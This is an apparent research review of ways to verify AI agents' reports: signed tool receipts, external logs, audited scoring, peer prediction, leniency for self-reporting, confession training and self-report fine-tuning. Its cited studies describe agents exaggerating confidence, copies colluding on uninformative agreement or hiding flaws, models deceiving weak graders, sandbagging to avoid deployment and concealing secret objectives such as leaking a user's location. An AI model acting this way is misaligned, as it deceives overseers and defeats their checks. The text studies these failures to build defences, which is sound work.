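An evidence ledger lists each of an agent's claims with the evidence for it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the agent submits each claim with the type of evidence and its location. If it claims that a stored savings goal is $20,000, code looks up the stored value. If it claims that a report blames overspending on one-off purchases, a separate model checks the claim using only the cited passage. The system can't retrieve the source cited for a claim that the agent emailed a report, so it rejects that claim. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent can't declare a task complete until every required answer has passed such checks, and it can't write the requirements during the run.

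A ledger can prove that a cited source contains a certain value, but it is less reliable for judging whether the evidence supports a claim. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested an AI agent on 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets. The agent classified the relation between claim and evidence correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It sent 1,270 of 1,435 problematic claims back to the author, but also 295 of 900 supported ones.

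This works as a prompt for the author to look again, but penalties based on it would be harsh. With g = 1 and F = 9, a developer who penalized every flagged claim would have to check about 17% of claims. An honest agent would lose 0.5 per claim on average, half the gain from an undetected lie.

An agent may also invent the evidence, a weakness that receipts address. A receipt records a single tool call and carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools signs the receipts, and the model never has the key. Each receipt includes the tool's name, the number of results and the main facts from the output. The model labels each of its claims as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and code compares the claims with the receipts.

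Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed responses, 1,200 of which contained an inserted falsehood. The system caught 91% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, taking under 15 milliseconds per response. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. The rates may differ for falsehoods that agents produce themselves. A receipt is valid even when the tool returned wrong data, and it can't show that the agent interpreted the data correctly or reasoned well from it.

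A record with a valid signature can still be irrelevant to the claim being checked. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) records separately whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded, since a receipt for a failed call proves only that the call took place. In *ClaimReceipt* (2026), generic signed receipts settled none of 12 claims about the results of AI evaluations, while receipts designed for those claims settled all 12.

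#### Who signs the record

If the company that operates the agent holds the signing key, it can sign false receipts. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's call should sign instead. When an agent sends a payment, for example, the payment service would sign a receipt, encrypt it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could then forge the receipt without the service's help.

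Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason yet to issue such receipts and could collude with the operator. An agent that makes no call leaves no receipt, so the scheme can prove that an agent contacted a service but not that it did nothing else. The scheme would help little with the forty-file review if the agent reads the files from a local disk, because no outside service is involved.

#### What an intact log leaves out

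Records can also be protected after they are written. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how an organisation can compute a digital fingerprint of a record and store it with an outside party. The fingerprint shows that the record hasn't changed and that it existed by a certain time, but not that it was true or that no other records are missing.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that better signatures can't reveal actions left out of an agent's log. Suppose the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved third and left it out. The log would be the same either way, so nobody who sees only the log can conclude that every email had approval. Checking this requires a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes, such as the log of a mail gateway that every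 email must pass through.

In a constructed case from the same work, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from its account. An auditor still can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues also cite a preprint, *Hearsay*, in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. Linking the log entries with fingerprints exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

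Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved email refutes the claim that a person approves every email, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, "undecidable", and ask the auditor to name the record that would settle the question. The developer could get such a record for her forty files by having a file server she controls log everything it sends to the agent. If the agent never requested one of the files, that would refute the claim that it reviewed them all, but requests for all forty would not show that it read them carefully.

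### Auditing confidence when agents compete

An audit can supply the outcome that a scoring rule needs, but it can't show that a stated confidence of 80% was a lie, because an honest agent that says 80% is wrong one time in five. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a scoring rule to sampled outcomes in a method called audited pivot scoring. Several agents each submit an answer and a confidence, and a platform passes on only the few answers with the highest confidence. Agents benefit from being selected, so they have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

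The platform pays agent i

T_i = −G_i − C_i + (z_i/q)[x_i y_i + ηS(r_i, y_i)].

The payment cancels G_i, the benefit the agent gets from being selected. x_i is the value of the agent's slot, or zero if the platform doesn't select the agent, and y_i is 1 if the agent's answer is right and 0 if not. S is one minus the Brier loss on the agent's stated confidence r_i, and η is the weight on that score. The platform checks each answer with probability q, including answers it didn't select, and z_i is 1 when it checks the agent's answer. Dividing by q keeps the average payment the same for any q. For example, if the platform checks one answer in ten, each check counts ten times.

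C_i is the pivot charge, which agent i pays for displacing other agents. To calculate it, the platform multiplies each other agent's stated confidence by the value of that agent's slot and adds up the results. It then subtracts this total from the highest total those agents could have reached if agent i had been absent.

Suppose there is one slot worth 1, selection brings a benefit of 1, and η is 1. A rival reports 0.7, while our agent believes its answer has a 0.5 chance of being right. If our agent reports 0.5, the rival gets the slot and our agent expects 0.75 from its score. If it reports 0.8, it takes the slot but loses 0.7 for displacing the rival. It also expects 0.5 from the chance that its answer is right and 0.66 from its score, for a total of 0.46. If its payoff were only the benefit of selection plus the Brier score, the same lie would raise that payoff from 0.75 to 1.66.

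More generally, the agent's expected payoff, excluding the score, increases with the total value of the allocation, calculated from its own belief and the others' reports. The platform maximises this total using the agent's report in place of its belief, so a truthful report leads to the best allocation for the agent. Many other reports might lead to the same allocation, but the Brier score gives the truthful one a strictly higher expected payoff.

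#### With and without a payoff calculator

The main experiment used 200 web-search queries, each with six agents competing for two slots. The agents ran on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhou and colleagues fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. In the first test, the agents had to work out the consequences themselves. When the payoff depended only on being selected, they raised their confidence by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of those initially below the cutoff moved above it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of those initially below the cutoff still moved above it. The researchers didn't test pivot scoring under these conditions.

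In the second test, a calculator showed each agent the expected payoff from every report it could make, without marking the best one. The test compared pivot scoring with Boutilier's compensation rule, which cancels the benefit of selection, leaving only the score as the payoff.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection and ranking as initial confidences | Chose a report with the best payoff |
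|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensation rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Both rules that cancel the benefit almost eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one did better on most measures, although pivot scoring had slightly fewer crossings and a slightly lower Brier loss (0.403 against 0.412). However, the calculator computed the payoffs from the agent's initial confidence, which was always among the available reports, so the agent only had to find the largest number in a list. The result shows that models can follow the incentives when the payoffs are calculated for them.

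Pivot scoring has a clearer advantage when agents make mistakes, because an agent loses more from a false report that changes who gets a slot. In simulations with random errors in the payoffs, pivot scoring produced the wrong allocation 11.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the compensation rule. When the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, pivot scoring produced the correct allocation in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the compensation rule. In these simulations, a program chose the reports, not language models.

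Checking fewer answers makes the payments vary more. At an audit rate of one in ten, the variance was 15.4 times as high as under full auditing for the search queries, and 30.1 times as high for a second task, diagnosing database faults. The platform audited nobody in more than half of rounds. The added variance doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its average payment, but it could deter one that dislikes risk and would make training noisier.

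The guarantee of truthfulness also requires that agents don't collude or change their answers strategically, and that the platform cancels any benefit they get from being selected. If even a small benefit remains, an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating. And the platform must be able to find out whether each answer it audits was right.

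## Scoring agents against one another

Suppose the developer wants to know if a build (a compiled version of her software) has a fault, but she can't check for one herself and any fault might not appear for months. She can still have two agents inspect the same build and use each agent's report to score the other's.

### Predicting the other agent's report

Scoring agents against one another is called peer prediction, after the method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) set out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with online product raters and grant reviewers in mind. The method turns each report into a forecast of what another reviewer will report, and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast rather than rewarding agreement.

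Suppose half of all builds are sound and each agent's inspection gives the right result 80% of the time, with independent errors. An agent that sees "pass" expects its peer to report "pass" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that sees "fail" puts that probability at 0.32. The developer does the same calculation and treats a "pass" report as a forecast of 0.68 and a "fail" report as a forecast of 0.32.

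If the peer is truthful, an agent that sees "pass" and reports it expects a Brier loss of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. If it reports "fail" instead, its forecast is off by 0.36 and its expected loss rises by 0.36² to 0.3472. So each agent does best by reporting truthfully as long as the other does.

Rewarding agreement would also work in this example, but not when most builds are sound. If 90% are sound, an agent that sees "fail" still expects its peer to report "pass" with probability 0.62, so a reward for matching would lead it to hide the failure. Peer prediction would score a report of "pass" as a forecast that the peer will report "pass" with probability 0.78. The agent's expected loss would be 0.265 if it reported "pass" and 0.237 if it told the truth. Miller and colleagues raised the same concern about a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller.

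As with an ordinary scoring rule, the developer can scale up the scores until inspecting the build is worth an agent's effort. Large enough scores can also outweigh an agent's outside interest, such as a benefit from getting the build approved.

To make these calculations, the developer has to know how many builds are sound and how accurate the inspections are, and the agents have to agree with her on both. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past reports. An agent that knows something relevant beyond its inspection result may still distort its report, so Miller and colleagues would let it state that information too.

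Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the principal to know the agents' shared prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose many agents inspect a faulty build when 90% of builds are sound. About 80% see "fail", but on average they predict that only about 35% will report it, so "fail" scores well. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, researchers there are applying the method to areas including medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts.

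The principal can also learn the agents' beliefs as reports come in. In the method from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), she chooses payments that keep truthful reporting optimal for every set of beliefs she can't yet rule out, and lowers the payments as her estimates improve. The extra cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 times as many tasks raise it about tenfold. However, the proof assumes that agents think only about the current task and that their accuracy doesn't change. An agent that looked ahead might misreport early to influence later payments.

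### Agreement without inspection

If both agents always say "pass", each forecast of 0.68 is scored against a report of "pass", and the loss falls to 0.32² = 0.1024. This uninformative agreement scores better than truthful reporting and lets the agents skip inspecting. It is also stable, because an agent that expects its peer to say "pass" does best by saying it too. Scaling up the scores only makes the agreement more attractive. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that raters could collude to earn more.

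Later mechanisms weaken this incentive by comparing reports across several tasks. A simple version gives an agent one point when its report matches its peer's on the same build, and deducts one point when its report on one build matches its peer's on a different build. Truthful agents match 68% of the time on the same build and 50% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.18 points. Agents that always say "pass" get zero. Victor Shnayder and colleagues developed a scheme of this kind in 2016. Han and colleagues note that no other equilibrium in that scheme gives agents a higher score than the truthful one.

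*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores two agents against each other using determinants. The method splits a batch of tasks into two halves and, for each half, counts how often both agents said "pass", how often both said "fail", and how often they disagreed in each direction. The determinant is the number of joint passes times the number of joint fails, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The payment is the product of the two halves' determinants, so the method needs at least four tasks. An agent that turned a quarter of its "fail" results into "pass" would lose about 44% of its expected payment. The average payment is never negative, but individual payments can be, contrary to what the paper states.

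The table applies all three rules to the original example, with the determinant payment calculated for four builds.

| What both agents do | Brier loss (lower is better) | Matches minus cross-matches | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 0.218 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Always say "pass" | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 0.218 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Say "pass" if the build's serial number is even | 0.102 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

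Agents earn the same score for reporting the opposite of the truth as for reporting the truth. Han and colleagues cite a proof that no scheme can rule this out unless it uses prior knowledge. The reversal does little harm, because the reports still contain all the information, and checking them against a few builds with known faults would reveal it.

Agents that base their reports on the serial numbers are a more serious problem. Their reports contain no information about the builds, yet the agents earn almost three times the truthful payment under the second rule and almost eight times under the third. The guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that agents' reports are related only through what each agent saw when inspecting the build. Two agents that can both see an irrelevant detail can coordinate on it without exchanging a message.

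### Experiments with language models

Most agents' reports are paragraphs of text, so nobody can calculate by hand how one report should predict another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a separate language model, which they call the expert, do it. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. The second participant earns

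log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

where A_s is its own answer and A_t is the answer to predict. An answer scores well if it makes the other answer less surprising.

Subtracting the second term is meant to remove the reward for uninformative agreement, but whether it does depends on what the expert knows. In the build example, truthful agents score about 0.07 on average. If both agents always say "pass" and the expert knows this, they score zero because the expert already expects the report. If the expert still assumes that the agents inspect the builds, they score log(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31.

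The main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

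The researchers also tested whether the scores could tell honest from deceptive answers without any training. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is shown because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

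The appendix shows a less regular pattern. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored its deceptive version on 80% of questions. But the honest version won equally often when a 7-billion-parameter expert was used with a participant about a fifth of its size, and a 3-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the higher score on most questions. Scores correlated only weakly with the correctness of individual answers. The correlation was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, compared with 0.24 for the best direct judge.

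The results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects.

Chen and colleagues tested their determinant payment on multiple-choice questions. One model proposed answers, and three 7-billion-parameter models judged them. After each round, the method shifted the judges' probabilities toward the verdicts that earned more, without retraining any of the models. The table gives the accuracy of the judges' majority vote.

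| Benchmark | Best method without peer payments (%) | With peer payments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 22.5 |

GPQA questions have four options, so 22.5% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, the judges started between 42% and 63% and all finished within a percentage point of 69%, so the weaker ones may have mostly adopted the strongest one's answers. None of the models had a reason to lie. One of the other methods rewarded each judge for agreeing with the model that proposed the answers, but none rewarded the judges simply for agreeing with one another. The gains therefore show that the procedure can combine models' knowledge, but not that its rewards made any model more honest.

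### Side bets on the other agents

Peer scores can also elicit what an agent wants or is able to do. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, a principal who can offer unlimited rewards can implement any policy the agents are able to carry out, provided that every type of agent has different beliefs about the others. The reward for reporting type t̂ has two parts:

Λ[2β(t′) − Σβ²] − u.

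β is what an agent of type t̂ believes about its peers' types, and β(t′) is the probability it assigns to the types they actually report. Σβ² is the sum of its squared probabilities, and u is the payoff it would get from the action. The bracketed term is a version of the Brier score, scaled by Λ. Subtracting u removes the agent's interest in the action, and any action outside the policy earns minus infinity.

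Scoring agents against one another can separate the eager and cautious reviewers, which no bonus could do in the single-agent model. The developer wants to give wide permissions only to the cautious reviewer, who values them at 4, while the eager reviewer values them at 5. If the eager reviewer claims to be cautious, it gets permissions worth 5 to it and only 4 is deducted from its reward, so it gains 1 before the score is applied.

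Suppose eager reviewers think there is a 60% chance that the other reviewer is eager, while cautious reviewers think the chance is 40%. Lying then lowers the eager reviewer's expected score by 0.08Λ, so a Λ of 12.5 is enough to deter a lie that gains the reviewer 1 point. If the beliefs were 51% and 49%, Λ would have to be 1,250, and the reward would swing by 50 points depending on what the other reviewer reported. If both types of reviewer held the same belief, no Λ would deter the lie.

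The paper's example uses the same method to control actions. In a version adapted to builds, two reviewers both like to approve. If the build is sound, neither sees a flaw, and if it is faulty, exactly one does. A reviewer that sees the flaw is certain that the other saw nothing, while a reviewer that sees nothing gives that a probability of two thirds. With Λ set to 1, either reviewer would lose 2/9 by lying about what it saw, so the developer can have both approve only when neither reports a flaw.

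The idea goes back to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who showed in 1985 and 1988 that a principal can generally use payments to extract agents' private information when that information is correlated across agents. Miller and colleagues built on the same result. Bergemann and colleagues present their version as a benchmark and acknowledge that a practical scheme may need to depend less on the details of agents' beliefs. Their version requires the principal to know what every type of agent believes, whereas Qiu and colleagues' expert supplies the probabilities itself.

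### Making biased agents compete

Bergemann and colleagues also show how two agents can correct each other's biases without reporting anything. Both agents know the right action θ, such as how many hours of testing a build needs, but one prefers θ + b₁ and the other prefers θ + b₂. The principal doesn't know θ or either bias, but she knows a rule linking the biases. The rule must give the agents opposite biases, so that the further one leans toward too much testing, the further the other leans toward too little.

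In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite, and the scheme reduces to penalizing both agents for the squared gap between their actions. Suppose the biases are +0.3 and −0.3, and each agent also loses the square of the distance between its action and its preferred number. Without the penalty, each action is 0.3 away from θ. If the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap, the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. The principal can bring the actions as close to θ as it likes by increasing the penalty.

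If the biases were unequal, penalizing disagreement alone would make the agents settle somewhere other than θ. If the first agent's bias is always twice the second's in the opposite direction, the scheme penalizes the first agent about twice as heavily. The small remaining gap between their actions reveals the size of the biases, and the scheme uses it to cancel them. This correction fails if the principal is wrong about how the biases are related. For example, if she assumes they are equal and opposite when they are +0.3 and −0.1, the agents settle around θ + 0.1.

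### Copies of one model

A developer can get a second agent most cheaply by running the first one again, but copies of one model are likely to share a bias in the same direction. If both are biased toward 0.3 hours too much testing, they choose the same number, so the gap between them is zero and coupled rewards don't correct the bias.

Copies may also make the same mistakes. If two agents are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, two reports of "pass" make it about 94% likely that the build is sound. If the agents always make the same errors, the second report adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. Chen and colleagues argue that their judges' errors are independent because the models run separately. But such models can still have learned the same misconception, and two of the three judges come from the Qwen family.

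Shared errors can make an agent hide a flaw it has found. Suppose one copy notices a flaw and knows that other copies miss it nine times out of ten. Under the scoring rule in the original example, the copy expects to lose 0.43 by reporting "fail" and only 0.14 by reporting "pass". The rule rewards it for predicting its peer's report, which in this case is usually wrong.

Coordination is also easier for copies. The proofs show only that no agent gains by lying alone, but a copy that works out that "pass" scores highest can expect the others to reach the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four Llama copies had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored better than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and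 the results were mixed when three were. None of these copies was trying to raise the group's score, so the experiment did not test deliberate collusion.

Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues prove that telling the truth is nearly optimal in a large enough group, even when agents' prior beliefs differ, but the proof requires each agent's prior to be an independent draw from a population. Under fairly mild assumptions about how much the priors differ, their formula also requires more than 1,300 participants and as many experts for 95% confidence that an agent would gain less than 0.1 by lying. Mixing model families is more promising. In tests with honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, three of each, smaller experts still detected deception better than larger ones.

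Schemes that depend on what each type believes about the others face a further difficulty, because a language model may have no stable beliefs about its peers. Bergemann and colleagues write that current agents might lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs, and that researchers disagree about this. If rewording the prompt changed an eager reviewer's estimate from 60% to 40%, the side bet would reward it for claiming to be cautious.

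If the developer can inspect some builds herself, she can make collusion less attractive by using her own result in place of the peer's. If she is as accurate as the agents and checks one build in ten, each of her checks must count about 16 times as much as a peer comparison for truthful reports to score at least as well as always saying "pass". Unlike audited pivot scoring, this doesn't require her to establish whether each report was right. But her errors have to be independent of the agents', so she can't delegate the checks to another copy of the agent.

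## Training agents to disclose their own failures

Audits and peer scoring try to catch a false report after the agent has sent it. The developer could save much of that effort if the agent told her what it had done wrong, but then she has to decide how to treat an agent that admits a failure. The agent will hide the failure and risk getting caught if the penalty is the same either way, but removing the penalty for admitted failures seems to encourage them.

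### A lighter penalty for coming forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, solve this problem for firms that report toxic spills and people who confess to crimes. An authority checks each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds breaking the rule. Someone who breaks the rule and stays silent therefore expects to lose ps. If the authority charges those who report themselves

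r = ps,

they lose nothing by reporting, and breaking the rule is exactly as unattractive as before. The authority no longer has to check the people who report.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 reviews, and the developer audits one report in ten and imposes a penalty of 10 for a hidden shortcut. The expected penalty for hiding a shortcut is 1, so the agent takes one whenever it gains more than 1 by doing so, say in 200 reviews. The developer does 100 audits and finds about 20 of these shortcuts. If the developer also sets a penalty of 1 (or slightly less) for an admitted shortcut, the agent takes the same 200 shortcuts but admits them all. The developer then knows about all 200 and needs only 80 audits to check a tenth of the other 800 reports.

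She can't be much more lenient than this. If the penalty for an admission were only 0.5, the agent would also take every shortcut worth between 0.5 and 1. And if her audits missed half of the shortcuts they looked for, the average penalty for staying silent would be only 0.5, so she would have to lower the penalty for an admission to 0.5 too.

An agent might also admit a small failure to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority should check people who report no violation most often, people who report minor violations less often, and people who report the worst violations not at all. The best rate of checking for a report that costs r is

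(r_max − r)/(s − r),

where r_max is the charge for admitting the worst violation. If the developer charges 1 for admitting a serious failure and 0.5 for a minor one, she should audit 10% of clean reports and about 5% of minor admissions.

Leniency saves the developer little effort if a script already compares every report with the tool record, because the check runs whether or not the agent admits a failure. Handling admissions also takes work, and most of them concern failures she would never have found. With the numbers above, she saves effort only if handling an admission takes less than about a ninth of the work of an audit. But that calculation leaves out the main benefit she wants from an admission, the chance to redo the review before the release.

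### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards a model for admitting a failure, without penalizing it for the admission. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

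A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. The reward for the main answer depends, as usual, on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The judge's score applies only to the confession's text, so an admission cannot change the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and labelled each with the word count it should have had. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the required word counts.

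In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, an admission replaces the risk of getting caught, so rewarding it would destroy deterrence. A model that confesses still faces that risk, because the ordinary grader examines its answer as strictly as before. The model also keeps any reward the answer wrongly earned. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and keep the proceeds as well. Confessions therefore inform the developer but don't improve the model's behaviour. If she later penalized the model for failures it had confessed, it would again have a reason to hide them.

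OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using relatively little computation and data. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step 25% of the time. The judge doesn't need the right answer, so almost any training task can include a confession.

The researchers then tested the model on tasks unlike those in training, designed to make it scheme, cheat on tests, break instructions or invent facts. On average, the model failed to comply and then did not confess in 4.4% of its responses. OpenAI calls this the false-negative rate, but it is a share of all responses, not of failures. At that rate, a model that fails in 20% of its responses does not confess to 22% of its failures, while one that fails in half of them does not confess to about 9%.

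If the model never admits to failures it didn't commit, 84.4% of responses come with a confession that reports no failures. About one in twenty of those responses contains a failure, compared with one in five responses overall. Almost all the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

### Why the truth may be the easiest thing to say

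Barak and colleagues argue that lying to the judge of a model's confession is usually a harder way to earn the reward than telling the truth. They accept that the judge can be fooled, as the grader of the model's answer can.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the model earns more reward on average by using the trick. In the confession, the model can deny using the trick, which might again work half the time, or it can point to the line of code that contains it. Admitting the trick earns more reward if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. The model can easily show where the trick is, and the judge can confirm one named fault much more easily than it can search a program for every possible fault.

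To test this, researchers trained a model on tasks like the chef's letter, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the false labels fooled the judge more often, so it became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

This supports the argument in cases where a fault is obvious once someone points it out. Skipping a file would be such a fault if the judge can see the tool record, but skimming a file would not.

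### More honest or more thorough

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. A separate judge knew what bad behaviour each test was designed to provoke and sorted the confessions into five groups. In the best group, the model admitted the behaviour and said it had caused the answer to fail. In the others, the model mentioned the behaviour without calling it a failure, said it was unsure, didn't mention it, or denied it.

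Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly right. When it had behaved badly, training mainly turned "unsure" into a clear admission. However, results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A principal would need to know that motive to predict what the agent will do next.

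It's unclear whether the improvement on the other tests came from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without this training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its faulty confessions before or after training. The training may instead have taught the model to check its work more thoroughly, or to be more willing to call a doubtful case a failure.

The model was probably not just learning the training judge's tastes, because a different judge with different instructions scored the tests. The word-count experiment is also some evidence that training improved honesty, because the model in that experiment had learned on its own to deceive a grader. But the researchers did not train a comparison model that learned the same deception without confessions, so it is unclear whether the model's admissions would have improved anyway.

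A more thorough confession is useful to a developer whatever caused it. The cause matters only if she wants to rely on confessions from an agent that has something to hide. To identify the cause, researchers would have to use a setting where the model lies in its confessions before training, then test whether training stops the lying. They could also ask for the same information in an ordinary follow-up question to see whether the special format makes a difference.

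The reasoning a model writes before it answers is an alternative to confessions as a source of information. Nobody trains that reasoning to be honest, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession may miss because it follows a fixed form. Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor confessions, reasoning or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though adding confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a report about broken instructions isn't designed to show. But confessions also work when a model answers without writing any reasoning.

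### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) studies a model that does lie under questioning. The paper's method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions. Each appears twice in the training data, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no. GPT-4.1 learned to produce both the answers and the truthful replies, so the training taught it to make mistakes on purpose and then admit them.

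The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside address. They instructed the model not to reveal the objective. Afterwards, an interrogator asked it a multiple-choice question about whether it had hidden goals.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. After training, the model almost always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 would mean that it admitted every hidden objective and made no false admissions. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. A detail counted only if it came up in at least half of ten repeated interrogations.

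Asking the model a multiple-choice question first and then open ones worked better than asking straight away what its secret objective was. Asking whether it was causing harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives were wasteful but not obviously harmful.

The trained model still pursued its hidden objectives about as often as before. It admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, so the method was better at revealing the model's objectives than its actions.

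The model may have made these admissions partly because it had become less obedient, since it could be honest only by breaking an instruction to keep quiet. After training, it followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues trace this drop to the half of the training in which the model gives false answers. They think the drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause. The model could also read its objectives in its instructions. A model may be less able to describe an aim that it acquired in training.

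#### Why the model had to make the mistakes itself

In one variation, Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. Before this training, it already correctly judged such answers 99% of the time, so it had little to learn. Training the original model to give wrong answers, with no admissions, lowered that figure to 72%, which left some dishonesty for admissions training to correct.

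Developers need training tasks in which the agent would otherwise conceal something, because they can't expect much from teaching it to admit faults it would have admitted anyway.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built training data from examples in which a model is pushed to deceive someone and answers honestly. In one, a car adviser instructed to play down dangerous faults tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When asked whether its advice was honest, it admits that it minimized a serious problem.

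The researchers tested honesty training on five kinds of dishonest model. Three had been trained to lie, including one that followed encrypted instructions and denied having any. Training on unrelated examples raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that described an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. The hardest case was a model trained to exploit its graders' preferences and hide it. After honesty training, the model revealed this in 36% of responses, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

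Such tests assume that the model knows it is lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. A model that has come to believe a false statement has no lie to admit. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for a model they trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. But when they quoted the model's solutions back to it, it could usually tell which were wrong.

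An agent can also report itself while it works. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. After this training, much less misbehaviour succeeded undetected.

### Two rewards in one set of weights

The two rewards in confession training are formally separate, but both update the same model, so a habit learned from one may affect the behavior trained by the other. For example, a model that learns to deceive its grader might also be deceptive in its confessions.

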